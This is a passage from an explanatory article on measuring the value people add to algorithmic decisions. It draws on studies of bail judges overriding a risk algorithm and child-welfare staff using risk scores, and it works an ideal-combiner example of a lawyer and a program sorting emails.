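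A negative result is harder to interpret. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, just six of them affected the score, and the result wasn't significant (p = 0.061), although the doctors did have extra information. The test can also miss knowledge that doesn't change people's answers. If a doctor thinks one patient is sicker than another but admits both, her decisions don't show that opinion. Someone might also have useful information but consistently draw the wrong conclusion from it, in which case swapping answers would improve the score. And when testers match every input, the test doesn't measure whether people read those inputs better than the current machine.

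When people act on their judgement, a positive result can't show that their actions helped. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applied the same kind of test to college advisers, asking whether their actions were related to students' later grades and persistence after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. Such a relationship could appear because advisers met more often with students who answered their emails, for example, and those students might have done well anyway. The study recommends looking for other evidence, such as advisers' own accounts of what they knew and how they used it.

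### The score of an ideal combiner

The swap test can show that people have extra information, but not how much it is worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures its value by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker could do with both answers. This decision-maker knows from past cases how often each combination of answers occurs with each outcome, and always makes the choice with the best expected result.

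Suppose the lawyer and the program each sort the same 1,000 emails independently:

| Program's answer | Lawyer's answer | Emails | Actually relevant | Best decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | 400 | 380 | Keep | 380 |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | 120 | 90 | Keep | 90 |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | 80 | 60 | Keep | 60 |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 400 | 30 | Reject | 370 |

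The program alone gets 860 right and the lawyer alone 840. The ideal combiner gets 900. If R stands for the best score that anyone could reach with the answers in brackets, the value that the lawyer adds to the program is

R(program, lawyer) − R(program) = 900 − 860 = 40 emails

Now suppose the firm gives her the final say and the team gets 850 right, fewer than the program's 860. The combiner's score shows that she has useful information but uses it badly. When she and the program disagree, she is right three times in four if she calls the email relevant, but only one time in four if she calls it irrelevant. The firm could let her add emails to the program's list of relevant ones but not remove any. If the combiner had also scored 860, no way of using her answers would have helped, and the firm could have stopped paying for them.

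The best decision depends on how bad each mistake is. Guo and colleagues use the example of someone who loses 100 points by getting wet and 50 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. The same threshold would apply to the emails if missing a relevant one were twice as bad as keeping an irrelevant one.

When the answers are more complicated than yes or no, testers need a statistical model to estimate the probabilities, and they should score it on fresh cases. The result is a ceiling only for decisions based on the information given to the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a similar benchmark for teams that must choose between the person's answer and the machine's. The lawyer's team could gain at most 40 emails by choosing between the two. But a person who takes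 a second look at a case may find an answer that neither gave at first, as seems to have happened with the spinal X-rays.

Testers also have to repeat the calculation when the machine changes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a benchmark score reflects how useful a machine's answers are alone, while a team's performance depends on how useful they are in combination with the person's. A new program might get 895 emails right because it has learned to catch the ones that the lawyer used to catch for it. If the combiner still scored 900, her contribution would fall from 40 emails to five.

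Guo and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited online. Working with a model improved people's scores more, compared with working unaided, when the model had more of the information their own answers lacked. This gain in augmentation suggests that an organisation choosing a machine to advise people should consider what the machine adds to their answers as well as how accurate it is on its own.

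### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for useful overrides of an algorithm's recommendations in 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the 62 judges saw a risk score, a recommendation to release or detain, and a report with details the algorithm didn't use. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

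The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Holding the release rate constant matters because a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm hasn't necessarily misjudged anyone.

As in the New York study, the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, so the machine-only result is an estimate that depends on cases reaching judges more or less at random. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score.

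Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

The finding that a minority of judges beat the algorithm is the most interesting one for anyone designing a hybrid, but it is also among the least certain. The estimate that 90% of judges do not beat the algorithm has a standard error of six points, so the true share who do could be from zero to about 22%. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This shows that some judges are consistently better than others, but not that the best are better than the algorithm. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the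 algorithm's, but the researchers had picked that group using the same cases, so luck probably inflates its lead.

To see why the judges differed, Angelova and colleagues built a program that predicted their decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The predicted decisions of the stronger and weaker judges led to almost the same misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were worse. Both groups therefore seem to have used the recorded facts similarly and everything else differently.

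The weaker judges often made the kind of exception that Dawes, Faust and Meehl criticized. They were much less likely than the stronger judges to release someone with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

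A city can't easily use these differences to choose better judges. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict who was in the stronger group. Former police officers were less likely to be in it, but that was the only clear pattern among the eight characteristics tested, so it may be due to chance. The city would have to track each judge's results over hundreds of cases, then limit overrides by those who did badly, as the hiring study's results suggested for recruiters.

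### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to estimate the risk to the children. A technical fault gave the program some wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of real counts, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

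Staff seem to have compensated for many of the errors. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They corrected less when the score was too high, and the correction was clear only at the top of the scale. The highest scores carried a label that meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this label, but 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

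The investigations gave some support to these choices. When a report's displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led the agency to offer services, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. But the agency's staff also decided whether to offer services, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the reports that staff turned away.

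Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the program. They could still hear the call and look up the original records, and they had made these decisions without a score before 2016. They may therefore have reached their own view and given the score little weight. The study reports no result for the program alone, observed or estimated. It shows that people were some protection against a program with faulty inputs, but not that they would improve on one that worked properly. Because many of the errors were false zeros, an automatic check of the inputs might have caught them at less cost.

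### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's history with the agency. The teams made every decision, and they wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

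The trial covered 4,681 children and used hospital records to measure harm, so the results didn't depend on the agency's own opinion of its work. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index that combined six signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a result that only just reaches significance (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six signs before the trial but not the way of combining them, though other ways gave similar results.

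Teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, which left them more time to consider the new allegation and what had changed at home. They didn't investigate more families or shift their attention towards those with high scores. Their choices improved most in complicated cases.

Teams with the score did better than teams without it, so the trial showed augmentation. It had no machine-only group, because letting the program decide would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated how the program would have done alone and concluded that the teams probably did better. But the text of calls never reached the servers the program ran on, so the estimate compares the teams with a program that couldn't use the new allegation. A program that could read the call would be a stronger baseline.

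### Extra facts, machine faults and incomplete objectives

These studies contain three different sources of human value, and each needs its own measurement:

| What the person contributes | Example | How to measure it | How to check whether a machine could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts | A patient takes blood thinners | Swap test with matched inputs, then the ideal combiner's score | Give the machine the fact and run it again |
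| Detection of machine faults | A risk score is too low because of false zeros | Compare overrides on faulty and sound cases | Add an automatic check of inputs and outputs |
| Correction of an incomplete objective | The law requires an investigation whatever the risk score | Score every system by the objective as written and as completed | Add the missing aim to the machine's instructions |

Measuring how well people detect faults requires counting false alarms as well as catches. Suppose a program makes a serious error on 100 of 10,000 cases. A person who catches 60 of these but wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 sound cases adds 99 new errors, leaving 39 more errors than the program made alone. If the program failed on 500 cases, the same person would catch 300 and spoil 95, leaving 205 fewer. Staff can therefore reduce errors during a breakdown and add errors the rest of the time. Testers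 can plant faults at random in old cases to measure both rates without putting anyone at risk. They should plant them about as often as real faults occur, because people may become more watchful when they see many.

In Colorado, the program's objective was incomplete. It predicted which children would enter foster care, but the agency wanted to know which families an investigation would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. State law also required teams to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and barred them from investigating a family with a long history if the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect.

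The law told the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily claim that the algorithm's objective was incomplete. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether other aims could explain the results. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally than the algorithm did, but these judges also tended to predict misconduct better. Concern for fairness therefore doesn't explain the weaker judges' results.

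Once someone has noticed a missing aim, a machine can often pursue it too. For instance, a fixed rule could send every allegation of sexual abuse to an investigator. Some aims will be too vague to write down in advance, but the people who set the objective can review a sample of cases on which the team and the machine disagreed, without knowing which made which decision, and say which choice they wanted.
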